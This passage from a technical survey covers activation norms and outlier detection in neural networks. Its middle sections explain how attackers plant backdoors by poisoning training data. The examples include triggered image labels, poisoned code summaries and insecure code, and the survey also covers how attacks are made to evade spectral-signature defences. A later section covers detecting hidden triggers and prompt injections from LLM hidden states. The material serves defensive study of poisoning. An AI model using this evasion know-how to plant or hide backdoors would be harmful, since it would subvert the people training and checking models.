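The norms also depend more on the model's design than on the images. Delisle and Tan measured patch norms for the same 512 small photographs in several versions of DINOv2-base, including one trained with registers and two in which they copied the strongest activations of selected internal units to an added token.

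| Version of the model | Largest patch norm divided by the median | Variance along the top principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.2 | 96.2% |
| Two units redirected to an added token | 18.6 | 75.7% |
| Fifty units redirected to an added token | 2.3 | 4.0% |
| Trained with four registers | 1.7 | 4.0% |

An image that produces a patch token with 57 times the median norm in the standard model produces no such token in the model with registers, so the token's unusual norm isn't caused by something unusual in the photograph.

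Other systems discard these patches. *Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) presents a method for reducing the number of image tokens in models that handle both images and text. The method first finds the layer with the highest ratio of the largest change in any patch vector to the median change. In that layer, it takes the ten vectors with the largest norms and finds the coordinate where they have extreme values, which is number 650 in the image encoder CLIP-ViT-L. It uses the norm only to find this coordinate, and from then on excludes every patch whose value there exceeds 50 in absolute value.

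### Filters for training sparse autoencoders

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders also tend to treat high-norm tokens as a nuisance. The training minimises squared error, so a token with 20 times the usual norm and the same relative error adds 400 times as much to the loss as an ordinary token.

The filters use different criteria. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, excludes tokens by type, leaving out padding and the markers for the beginning and end of a text. *BrainPatch*, an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, excludes the first position, where its developer measured a norm of 11,052, compared with an average of about 70.

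In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained autoencoders for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and dropped activations with extremely large L2 norms to stabilise the reconstruction objective. These outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially at the first token. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't give the norm threshold it used.

Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on the autoencoders for Qwen3-8B. They took the median over a calibration set of 50,000 activations, so the cut-off didn't vary from batch to batch. All three cut-offs removed 0.80% of tokens at layer 7 and 0.82% at layer 18. The texts were up to 128 tokens long, and one token in 128 is 0.78%, so the norm filter removed roughly one token per text, in all likelihood the first, which makes it in effect a position filter.

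At layer 7, removing this 0.8% of tokens lowered the top component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. The reconstruction error fell from 102% of the variance, which is worse than always predicting the average, to 24%. At layer 30, a cut-off of 20 times the median removed almost no tokens, while a cut-off of 10 times removed 0.82%. A multiple that works in the middle of a network can therefore miss the same kind of token near the end.

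Filtering out high-norm tokens during training makes an autoencoder worse if it later has to handle all tokens. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders without any activation whose length, after subtracting the mean, exceeded ten times the median over the training data. When they replaced GPT-2's activations with the reconstructions, the loss was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an autoencoder trained on everything. The filter hardly helped on GPT-2's ordinary tokens, where the unexplained share of the variance outside the top component was 13.4% with the filter and 13.6% without it. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this share was higher with the filter, at 34.3% versus 27.8%.

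A filter based on position would also fail in some models. Leaving out the first token works for GPT-2, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the top component still held 99.7% of the variance without that token. A median-based cut-off can remove high-norm tokens at any position, but their removal is not evidence that they are rare or corrupted.

### What to hold fixed when comparing norms

A token's norm can be evidence about its content only when compared with the norms of tokens that would have a similar norm for structural reasons. The comparison must use the same trained model, tokeniser settings and layer. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, Delisle and Tan found that the top component accounted for 5% of the variance at the input, 93% after the fourth layer, 45% after the eleventh and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies it never accounted for much more than 5%, so training had created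 the large norms.

Within a layer, first tokens, BOS tokens, and separators such as full stops and line breaks each need their own reference group. In the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, a norm of 900 is ordinary for a first token but extreme for a noun in the middle of a sentence. A filter that flags only large norms would also miss a first token with an unusually small norm.

We can then compute the median and the median absolute deviation separately for each group. The first full stop in a text may need a different group from the rest. A rare word might occur only once or twice in the reference texts, too few times for a useful median, so it would have to share a group with other words in similar positions. Long repetitions should have their own group, because their norms depend on the length of the run.

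## Finding poisoned training examples by their projection

A poisoned training example can have an ordinary activation norm and still stand out from other examples with the same label, because the activations of poisoned examples often share a direction. An attacker plants a backdoor by altering some training examples so that a hidden pattern, called the trigger, later controls the model's output. This trigger is part of the input, like the yellow square on the photographs of dogs labelled "cat", and is unrelated to the trigger direction of a transformer layer.

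A model with a backdoor behaves normally when the trigger is absent, so ordinary tests don't reveal the attack. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 poisoned images to the 5,000 training images in one CIFAR-10 class. In most runs, the network then gave the attacker's label to over 90% of the test images with the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92–93%.

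### The spectral-signature method

Tran and colleagues find the poisoned examples in seven steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. Group the training examples by label, and record the activation vector of each one at a late layer.
3. Subtract the group's mean from every vector in the group.
4. Compute the top right singular vector v of the centred matrix.
5. Score each example by the square of its projection onto v.
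6. In every group, remove the examples with the highest scores. Their number is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the defender expects.
7. Train a new network on the remaining data.

Grouping images by label puts the mislabelled dogs among real cats, where they differ most from the rest of the group. The method removes images from every class, even clean ones. If the defender expects up to 250 poisoned images, the method removes 375 from each of the ten classes, about 7.5% of the data.

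In nine of 18 runs with 250 poisoned images, one round of removal removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, it missed 57. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as it did on a network trained only on clean data.

### Why a shared shift creates a dominant direction

Suppose a share e of a class is poisoned, and the average poisoned vector differs from the average clean one by a vector D. The class mean then moves by eD. Relative to the new mean, clean examples lie at −eD on average and poisoned ones at (1 − e)D. The variance that this adds along D is

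(1 − e) × e²‖D‖² + e × (1 − e)²‖D‖² = e(1 − e)‖D‖²

For a shift of length 10 and a clean variance of 1 in every direction, the result depends heavily on the poisoned share:

| Poisoned share | Variance added along D | Total variance along D | Squared cosine between v and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.75 | 5.75 | 0.95 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.66 |
| 0.5% | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.14 |

The last column applies the limit of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi to 5,000 examples in 1,000 dimensions. With 5% poisoned, v points almost exactly along D, so the method uses the tendency of outliers to pull v toward their own direction. With 0.5% poisoned, v is mostly noise. Real activations also vary more in some directions than in others, and at that rate any natural direction with a variance above 1.5 would have a larger variance than D.

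Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the method works. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, it is enough that

‖D‖² ≥ 6σ²/e

Some threshold on the size of the projection then misclassifies less than a share e of each group. When σ = 1, the condition requires a shift of length about 11 for e = 5% and about 35 for e = 0.5%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the data are Gaussian, a shift of 10 leaves the two groups hardly overlapping along D, yet it narrowly fails the condition at 5%. Even when the condition holds at 5%, the guarantee would allow up to 237 clean images above the threshold in a class of 5,000 with 250 poisoned images.

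### The same shift in the norm and in the projection

The shift of length 10 is ten standard deviations along D, but it is much harder to detect from the norm. In 1,000 dimensions with unit variance in each, the squared distance of a clean example from the clean mean averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The shift adds 100 on average, or about 2.2 standard deviations.

| Measure | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Difference in standard deviations |
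|---|---|---|---|
| Squared norm | 1,000 ± 45 | 1,100 ± 49 | 2.2 |
| Projection onto D | 0 ± 1 | 10 ± 1 | 10 |

If 5% of the examples are poisoned and the defender removes the 7.5% with the largest norms, about a third of the poisoned examples remain. If the defender instead removes the 7.5% with the largest projections onto D, practically none remain. The norm does worse because it adds up the random variation in all 1,000 dimensions, while the projection includes the variation in only one.

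These norms are distances from the clean mean, m. An ordinary feature norm, measured from zero, can change even less. The shift D changes the average squared norm by 2m·D + ‖D‖², which is negative if D points sufficiently against m.

In one experiment by Tran and colleagues, adding poisoned planes to the bird class moved the mean activation vector by 6.19, but its length rose only from 78.75 to 78.86. The shift was therefore nearly perpendicular to the mean, to within about 1.3 degrees. In another experiment, poisoned cars raised the top singular value of the cat class from 1,017 to 1,884, while the length of the mean rose only from 89.41 to 89.69.

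They also plotted the norms of 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images. The norms of the two groups overlapped substantially, but their projections onto the top singular vector were clearly separate. The same method failed on the raw pixels. The network has to learn to use the trigger before the shift is large enough to detect.

### When natural variation is larger

A class with natural subgroups may vary more between these subgroups than between clean and poisoned examples. To test whether this could hide the shift caused by poisoning, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", and added poisoned cars to it. The method still removed every poisoned car in all eight runs.

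*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports more failures of the spectral-signature method. The poisoned examples were trucks with one altered pixel, labelled as deer. With 500 poisoned trucks, the method reduced the trigger's success from 94.2% to 0.4%. With 250, success fell only from 89.0% to 88.0%. With 125, it rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, because the method had removed clean deer instead of poisoned trucks. Tran and colleagues usually succeeded with 250 images, so the outcome also depends on the trigger and the classes.

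The top singular vector can miss poisoned examples when the clean images vary more along other directions. Suppose the clean variance is 9 along one axis and 1 along another, and poisoning shifts 5% of the examples by 10 along the second axis. The total variance along the second axis is then 5.75, so the top singular vector follows the first axis, where poisoned examples look ordinary.

Hayase and colleagues address this by whitening, which rescales the data so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. In this example, the first axis then has a variance of 1 and the second still has 5.75, so the poisoned direction has the largest variance. They estimate the clean covariance for this rescaling with a robust method that limits the influence of poisoned examples. Ordinary whitening would use the covariance of all the examples and give both axes a variance of 1, which hides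 the shift again. In a test with 125 poisoned images and three triggers, their method caught none without whitening, 37 with ordinary whitening and 123 with robust whitening.

They also compared the squared norm with the squared projection after whitening. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after removal:

| Poisoned images | Different triggers | Squared norm | Squared projection | Mixed score |
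|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3 | 118 | 0 |
| 250 | 2 | 69 | 97 | 30 |
| 62 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The norm did better than the projection in two of the three cases. According to Hayase and colleagues, strong attacks leave traces in several directions, and a single projection misses some of them. The norm is also less noisy here, because they first reduce the 4,096 coordinates to about 100 or fewer. Their mixed score uses every remaining direction but gives more weight to those with high variance. The top direction counts about 55 times as much as one with a variance of 1.

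### Code models and the number of singular vectors

Using several singular vectors can also reveal a shift that doesn't dominate. If the score is the sum of squared projections onto k directions, each with a clean variance of 1, its standard deviation is √(2k). A shift of 10 that lies within those directions adds 100 to the score, which is 22 standard deviations for k = 10, 10 for k = 50 and 2.2 for k = 1,000. Adding a few dozen directions therefore makes it more likely that they include D, and still leaves the shift easy to detect.

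Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested this on models that summarise Python functions. The poisoned functions contained extra code or renamed variables, and their summary was always the same false statement that the function loads safely from disk. The study covered 252 combinations of attack and defence settings, with 1 to 50 singular vectors. After each removal, the researchers retrained the model and measured how often the trigger still worked:

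| Poisoned share | 1 to 3 vectors | 10 to 50 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

Using more vectors helped greatly when poisoned examples were rare, as the variance formula suggests. The differences at 5% and 10% poisoning are smaller than the uncertainty in the averages, so they are weak evidence that fewer vectors work better there. When the defence succeeded at 1%, it removed 10% or 15% of the data, so at least nine in ten of the removed examples were clean.

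The usual setting for code models uses ten vectors and removes 1.5 times the poisoned share of the training examples. Le and colleagues found a better setting in six of nine attack scenarios. In one of them, the trigger's success rate fell from 100% to 4.3%. But they picked the best of 28 settings after measuring the results, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger.

A smaller test used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a more recent model, with 1% of the data poisoned. Going from 10 to 50 vectors halved the success rate of two kinds of trigger, but the third still worked every time. In one of the two improved cases, the share of clean examples in the remaining data was identical to four decimal places, so better detection is unlikely to explain that improvement.

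### When poisoned examples are too common

The method can also fail because too much of a class is poisoned. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, put a small white square on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10 images and gave them all the same label. The spectral score's AUROC fell as the number of poisoned images rose:

| Data | Share of all images poisoned | Share of target class poisoned | AUROC | AUROC with perfect ranking in the target class |
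|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1% | 4% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Chest X-rays | 5% | 16% | 94.0% | 94.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 89.4% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 93.4% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 54.5% | 77.8% |

Most of this decline comes from the way Tamang combined the classes. The score is an image's rank within its own class, so every clean class has some images that rank near the top. The last column gives the highest AUROC possible with these class sizes, which would occur if every poisoned image outranked every clean image in the target class. On the X-rays, the measured AUROC nearly equals this limit, so the projection separated the poisoned images from the clean images in the target class almost perfectly.

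Tamang doesn't explain why detection fails on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoned, but the derivation above suggests a reason. Clean examples lie e‖D‖ from the class mean along D, and poisoned ones lie (1 − e)‖D‖ from it. When 10% of a class is poisoned, the poisoned examples are nine times as far from the mean as the clean ones. At 50%, both groups are equally far from the mean, so the squared projection can't distinguish them. The direction is easiest to find at 50%, because e(1 − e) is largest there. The signed projection could still split the class in two, but it wouldn't show which half was poisoned.

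Activation clustering, which divides each class into two groups of similar activation vectors, caught at least 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays on average at every poisoning rate. It flagged nothing in CIFAR-10 at the 10% rate, probably because Tamang's version ignores any group that makes up more than 35% of its class. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) also combines clustering with the projection score to pick out suspicious examples when many participants train a shared model on their own data. *DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "spectral signature" for a different quantity, which it computes from how a single input's activations change between layers.

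### Attacks without a strong common shift

Some poisoned examples have no trigger. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, replaced secure code in the training data with insecure code that did the same job, and left the task descriptions unchanged. The highest F1 score for spectral signatures was 0.34, with 20% of the data poisoned. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1. The method flagged about 10% of the data at every poisoning rate, and flagging that many examples at random would have scored 0.13 when 20% were poisoned.

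The choice of activations may have contributed to this result. Improta took them from the encoder, the part of the model that reads the task description. Since the attack doesn't change the descriptions, these activations would contain little information about whether the code is secure. A program that scans the code itself for known security flaws reached 0.70 on the same data.

Attackers can also choose poisoned images whose activations resemble those of the target class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on such images, with 100 poisoned images for each pair of classes. The method flagged 135 images per pair, but for most pairs none of them were poisoned. Choosing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones. The poisoned images were therefore less extreme than average along the top direction.

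*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that no method can recognise a backdoor without assumptions about the data or the attack. Spectral methods rely on clean and poisoned examples being separable in the network's activations, and an attacker who knows this can design examples that aren't. A trigger can also look like an ordinary feature. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures, and the trained network then tended to classify other pictures with hats as cats. Tennis balls had a similar effect without any change to the training data, because ImageNet has a class for them. A high projection can therefore identify a group of examples with a strong shared feature, but it can't show whether an attacker put that feature there.

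## Using norms and directions to detect out-of-distribution inputs

The spectral signatures method detects poisoned examples as a group, because the trigger shifts all their activations in the same direction. An out-of-distribution image may appear on its own, so a detector has to compare a single activation vector with those of in-distribution images. Some detectors keep the vector's norm, some discard it, and some keep part of it. This choice can change FPR95 by more than 25 percentage points in the same network.

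### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector f lies from a class average, relative to how much the features usually vary in that direction. Its square is

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here μ is the mean feature vector of the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features around their class means. Suppose μ is zero and the variance is 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a norm of 3, but D² is 1 for the first and 9 for the second. Whitening the features and then taking the squared Euclidean distance from the mean gives the same result.

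The detector computes the distance from an image's features to every class mean, using one covariance matrix for all classes, and keeps the smallest. It rejects the image as OOD if this distance exceeds a threshold. The method implicitly assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

Müller and Hein checked both assumptions on ImageNet models. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a Gaussian distribution all have nearly the same norm. The norms in SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024 final features, varied much more, both within and between classes. Very large values were also far more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

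The classes in SwinV2-B also differed in shape. After whitening, a class's variance in a random direction differed from the shared variance by about 51% (root mean square). The difference was only 22% for ViT-augreg, a vision transformer trained with a carefully tuned mix of image alterations and regularisation. The norms in ViT-augreg also varied roughly as expected under a Gaussian distribution.

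The detector worked much better on ViT-augreg than on SwinV2-B, with an FPR95 of 31.3% versus 58.2% on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs checked to contain no ImageNet objects. SwinV2-B is nevertheless the better classifier, with an ImageNet accuracy of 87.1% versus 84.5%.

### Why short vectors look familiar

In SwinV2-B, images with larger feature norms had larger Mahalanobis distances, whether they were in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD). The detector therefore tended to reject images with large norms and accept those with small norms, including many OOD images. A ConvNeXt and a transformer trained with CLIP showed the same correlation, but ViT-augreg did not.

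Müller and Hein then changed only the length of the OOD vectors in SwinV2-B, multiplying each by the same factor and leaving the ID vectors unchanged. At twice the original length, the detector rejected every OOD image. At about half the original length or less, including zero, it accepted every one.

The definition of the distance suggests why a zero vector counts as familiar even though it belongs to no class. Σ is computed from the training images' deviations from their class means, so their average D² from those means equals the number of coordinates, 1,024 here. Most of this total comes from small random variation in many directions, and a shorter vector has less of it.

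Suppose that, after whitening, a class mean has length 20. An OOD vector has the same component of 20 along the mean and a perpendicular part of length 40. Multiplying the vector by a gives

D² = 400(a − 1)² + 1,600a²

| Factor a | D² from the class mean |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6,800 |
| 1 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 500 |
| 0 | 400 |

The vector is farther away than the average training image, but halving its length without changing its direction makes it much closer than average.

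This effect can also explain why the detector misses black and single-colour images, which often have short feature vectors. An earlier benchmark includes 17 kinds of simple artificial images, such as noise and plain colours. If we count a kind as missed when the detector accepted at least 10% of its images, the detector missed 5 kinds with a ConvNeXtV2, 10 with a SwinV2 and 14 with the CLIP transformer.

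### Discarding the norm

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its L2 norm before estimating the class means and the covariance matrix, and does the same for each new image. With this change, the three models missed none of the 17 kinds of artificial image.

They tested the method on 44 ImageNet models, using NINCO and four other OOD datasets. The table gives FPR95 for some of the models:

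| Model | NINCO, original | NINCO, normalised | Five datasets, original | Five datasets, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 58.2% | 31.3% | 41.6% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 34.6% | 18.4% | 27.8% | 18.8% |
| ViT-augreg | 31.3% | 35.7% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-augreg2 | 69.8% | 45.9% | 54.2% | 38.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 69.9% | 61.0% | 49.5% | 52.0% |
| Average of 44 models | 53.8% | 42.9% | 42.5% | 34.9% |

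Normalisation improved average detection performance across the five datasets for 41 of the 44 models. The exceptions were two augreg transformers and a ResNet-50. The augreg models already met the method's assumptions, so normalisation removed information without making the clouds more regular. For the ResNet-50, normalisation helped on NINCO but raised FPR95 from 32.2% to 43.0% on the three datasets least like ImageNet, so the norm apparently carried useful information about those images.

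ViT-augreg and ViT-augreg2 have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, but the final training stage used different learning rates and image alterations. This difference raised the original detector's FPR95 on NINCO from 31.3% with ViT-augreg to 69.8% with ViT-augreg2, although ViT-augreg2 is slightly more accurate on ImageNet. A norm threshold that works for one model may therefore fail after further training.

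Normalisation also spread SwinV2-B's false alarms over more classes. When the detector rejected 5% of the ID test images, or 2,500 images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after it. Images rejected at random would come from about 920 classes, so the false alarms were still concentrated in some classes after normalisation.

### Natural images and noise can differ in opposite ways

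Müller and Hein found that natural OOD images often have larger feature norms than ImageNet photographs, while artificial noise usually has smaller ones. This held for models with and without pretraining on a larger dataset.

Earlier studies found smaller norms for out-of-distribution inputs, and the hidden-classifier theory explains how these can arise. Müller and Hein note that these results came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. A large pretrained model may not meet the theory's conditions. It has also learned many features that its ImageNet classes don't need, and these could give an unfamiliar object a large norm.

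A detector that flags only short vectors could catch noise but miss most natural OOD images, and one that flags only long vectors could do the reverse. Averaging results over a mixture of OOD datasets can hide these failures, because good results on one kind of image offset poor results on another.

### Keeping part of the norm

The method FOLD shortens long vectors without making all vectors equally long. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide each feature vector h by a power of its norm:

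h′ = h/‖h‖^α

The new norm is ‖h‖^(1 − α). If two vectors have original norms of 10 and 20, the ratio of the larger new norm to the smaller is 2 when α = 0, about 1.74 when α = 0.2, about 1.41 when α = 0.5, and 1 when α = 1.

FOLD then scores an image by the curvature of the energy score with respect to the features. For a linear output layer, the total curvature has a simple form:

curvature = Σ pₖ‖wₖ‖² − ‖Σ pₖwₖ‖²

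Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k and wₖ is its weight vector. The formula measures how spread out the weight vectors of the plausible classes are. With two perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, the curvature is 0.5 when both classes are equally likely and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%. A high value therefore suggests an unfamiliar image. Longer feature vectors produce more extreme probabilities and usually lower curvature, so the norm affects the score through the network's confidence.

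The effect of normalisation depended on both the dataset and the score. The table gives AUROC for a ResNet-18, with ImageNet-200 standing for a 200-class subset of ImageNet:

| Training data and score | No normalisation | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, highest class probability | 89.83% | 91.92% | 92.01% |
| CIFAR-10, FOLD | 89.72% | 92.42% | 92.46% |
| ImageNet-200, highest class probability | 87.41% | 88.31% | 87.65% |
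| ImageNet-200, energy score | 87.51% | 87.38% | 64.92% |
| ImageNet-200, FOLD | 87.81% | 88.65% | 62.23% |

Park and colleagues attribute the collapse on ImageNet-200 to losing useful information in the norm. But the highest class probability, computed from the same fully normalised vectors, worked slightly better than it did without normalisation, so losing the norm can't be the whole explanation.

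Another likely reason is that full normalisation makes every vector, and therefore every logit, very small. Suppose an image's feature vector has length 20 and gives one class a logit of 10 and the other 199 classes logits of 0, so its energy score is 10.01. A second image with logits of 0.2 for all 200 classes has an energy score of 5.50, so the detector correctly treats the second image as less familiar.

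After we shrink both vectors to length 1, the first image has one logit of 0.5, and every logit of the second is 0.01. Their energy scores are now 5.302 and 5.308, so their order has reversed. When all the logits are small, the energy score depends mostly on their average instead of the largest one. The highest class probability still ranks the images correctly, at 0.82% and 0.50%. Shrinking the vectors also makes all the class probabilities nearly equal, so FOLD has little to measure.

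Rescaling every vector to a typical length such as 20 would discard the norm, just as normalising to length 1 does, but without shrinking the logits. Guglielmo and Masana's replacement method also removes differences in norm without shrinking the logits, because it gives all images the same fairly typical set of activations, and it improved the energy score on ImageNet. The results for normalising to length 1 therefore make the norm look more useful than it is.

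FOLD alone averaged an AUROC of 87.20% over four training datasets, compared with 86.28% for clipping activations as in ReAct and 87.91% for the two combined. The best α was near 1 for CIFAR-10 and about 0.2 for ImageNet. An automatic version of FOLD chooses α without OOD data by deleting the correct class's logit for familiar images and treating the results as unfamiliar. This version averaged 86.24%, slightly below clipping, so FOLD's advantage over clipping depended on a good choice of α.

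The successes of FOLD and Mahalanobis++ are compatible because vector length affects their underlying scores in opposite ways. A sufficiently long vector has a large Mahalanobis distance, which marks the image as unfamiliar, but its length also raises the largest logit, which marks the image as familiar under a confidence-based score. In a network where familiar images have longer vectors, the norm can therefore make the confidence score better at detecting unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis distance worse.

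### Extreme features in the training data

Unusual training images can also distort a detector's scores. The nearest-neighbour method stores the feature vectors of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the closest ones. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) observed in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that some stored features are far from the centre and closer to out-of-distribution images than to typical in-distribution images.

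Suppose one coordinate of the stored features is between −1 and 1 for every training image except one, where it is 5. An OOD image at 4 is 1 away from that training image along this coordinate. If we lower the extreme value from 5 to 1, the nearest training image is 3 away.

Liu and colleagues clip the stored features one coordinate at a time. They compute how far each value is from the coordinate's mean, choose a percentile of these distances as the limit, and move any value beyond the limit back to it. They leave the features of new images unchanged, whereas ReAct clips them. With a ResNet-50, clipping the stored features reduced the nearest-neighbour method's FPR95 by 5.65 percentage points on wildlife photographs, and results on textures stayed the same or improved slightly.

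They describe the wildlife photographs as close to the training data, but Park and colleagues classify the same collection as distant OOD data. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about OOD images that closely resemble ImageNet.

Limiting each coordinate of a vector does not have the same effect as limiting its norm. If all 512 coordinates are 1.5 standard deviations from their means, none is extreme, but the vector is about 34 standard deviations from the centre, compared with 23 for a typical vector. A limit of two standard deviations per coordinate would leave this vector unchanged.

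In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) divide the training images of each class into clusters and record the minimum and maximum of every feature in each cluster. For a new image, they count how many features fall outside each cluster's ranges and take the lowest count among the clusters of the predicted class.

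This method largely ignores overall length because it normalises most of its features first, but it detects values that are too low as well as too high. Its weakness is that a single extreme training image can widen a range, so Yahiaoui and colleagues suggest leaving out training images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

### Hidden states of language models

Detectors for language models mostly look for false answers or hidden behaviours rather than unusual prompts. In *D-Score*, Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) compute the singular values of the matrix of a text's hidden states at one layer. Their score is the number of values that are at least 1/τ times the largest, where τ is a fixed tolerance. They expect false statements to raise this number, because the model may represent both the statement and information that contradicts it.

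Multiplying the whole matrix by ten leaves the score unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on the overall norm. But a single token with a very large norm can change it. Suppose the first token contributes a singular value of 932, and the others are 120, 80, 50 and 20. With τ = 10, the count is 2. Without the first token, the largest value is 120 and the count is 4. Longer texts also tend to have larger singular values from their ordinary tokens, while the first token's norm stays about the same, so the score may partly reflect length. Raimondi and colleagues recommend calibrating the score separately for texts of different lengths.

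On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the score's AUROC was 63–67% for texts with factual errors and 57–62% for summaries with unsupported claims. These figures use the best layer for each model, so they are somewhat optimistic. At a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the score detected only 12–18% of the faulty texts.

Comparing two models can remove much of the structure that ordinary activations share. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public reference model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which are unlikely to contain a secret trigger. They then measure how far apart the two models' activations are at the final token of other prompts.

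The distance can be the L2 norm of the difference or a cosine distance, which ignores vector length. One suspect model had learned to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts with this trigger scored 40 standard deviations above ordinary prompts by L2 distance and 204 by cosine distance.

The cosine measure gave a larger separation than the L2 measure in 11 of 12 suspect models. But when Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked, the L2 measure gave the better ranking in seven models and the cosine measure in four, with one tie. Ignoring length therefore made the trigger stand out more but did not consistently improve the search for related prompts. Both measures were useful because they compared models, which an ordinary activation norm does not do.

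Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, looked for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an input to redirect the model. They translated each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token and trained outlier detectors on the predictions for clean prompts. The mean AUROC was 99.7% on five tasks where an earlier study had also reported nearly perfect detection. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it was only 80% and 67% on two tasks that test scientific knowledge.

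High accuracy from hidden states doesn't show that they add anything to simpler signals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first built a strong detector of wrong answers from the prompt, the response, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated responses. They then added a score computed from the hidden states. In the open-ended task, the models had to give the catalogue number of a security weakness or attack technique, and an error was a number that doesn't exist. The table gives AUROC:

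| Model and task | Prompt and output information | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open-ended | 98.89% | 94.38% | 99.05% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended | 97.12% | 91.48% | 97.52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 82.21% | 82.92% | 84.98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 76.89% | 79.16% | 80.75% |

When used alone, hidden states worked best in the open-ended task, but they added the least there because the other information already identified most of the errors. Li and colleagues also found that the apparent gain from adding hidden states depends on the baseline. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the gain was 6.0 percentage points when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, and 3.9 when it also included the full response.

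None of these four studies tests whether the raw activation norm alone can flag an unusual prompt. Their detectors extract information about errors, triggers and injections from hidden states using directions, differences between models or decoded predictions.

### A fair test of the norm

A direct test should first fix the model, layer and token position. In a language model, the last token of the prompt is a reasonable choice because its activation can depend on the whole text, and because this avoids the very large norm of the first token. In a chat model, this position often holds the same formatting token for every prompt, so differences in token identity don't affect the comparison.

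The next step is to collect ordinary inputs and divide them into three parts. The first is used to estimate the median, typical spread and dominant direction, the second to set the thresholds, and the third to measure the false-alarm rate. All three should resemble the inputs the detector will receive in use, including in length, language and format. Otherwise, the detector may flag inputs only because they are long or formatted differently.

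The number of ordinary inputs limits how precisely we can set a threshold. With 1,000 of them, a threshold that flags 5% will usually have a false-alarm rate on new ordinary inputs within about 1.4 percentage points of 5%. With 100, the margin is about 4.4 points.

Since unusual inputs can have either larger or smaller norms than ordinary ones, the test should initially flag both extremes, such as the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. Suppose ordinary norms are Gaussian and the norms of unusual inputs follow the same distribution shifted up by two standard deviations. A detector that flags only the highest 5% catches 64% of the unusual inputs, one that flags both extremes catches 52%, and one that flags only the lowest 5% catches about 0.01%. Flagging both extremes therefore misses some inputs that the correct one-sided test would catch, but it avoids the much larger loss from choosing the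 wrong side.

The norm should then compete with the projection onto a dominant direction and with a combination of the two. Because the norm already includes the projection, the combination works better with the projection s and the length of the remainder, ‖r‖. We can measure each in standard deviations from its average on ordinary inputs, square the two results and add them. If both are Gaussian and independent, a threshold of 5.99 gives 5% false alarms. The share of unusual inputs caught then depends on how they differ from ordinary ones:

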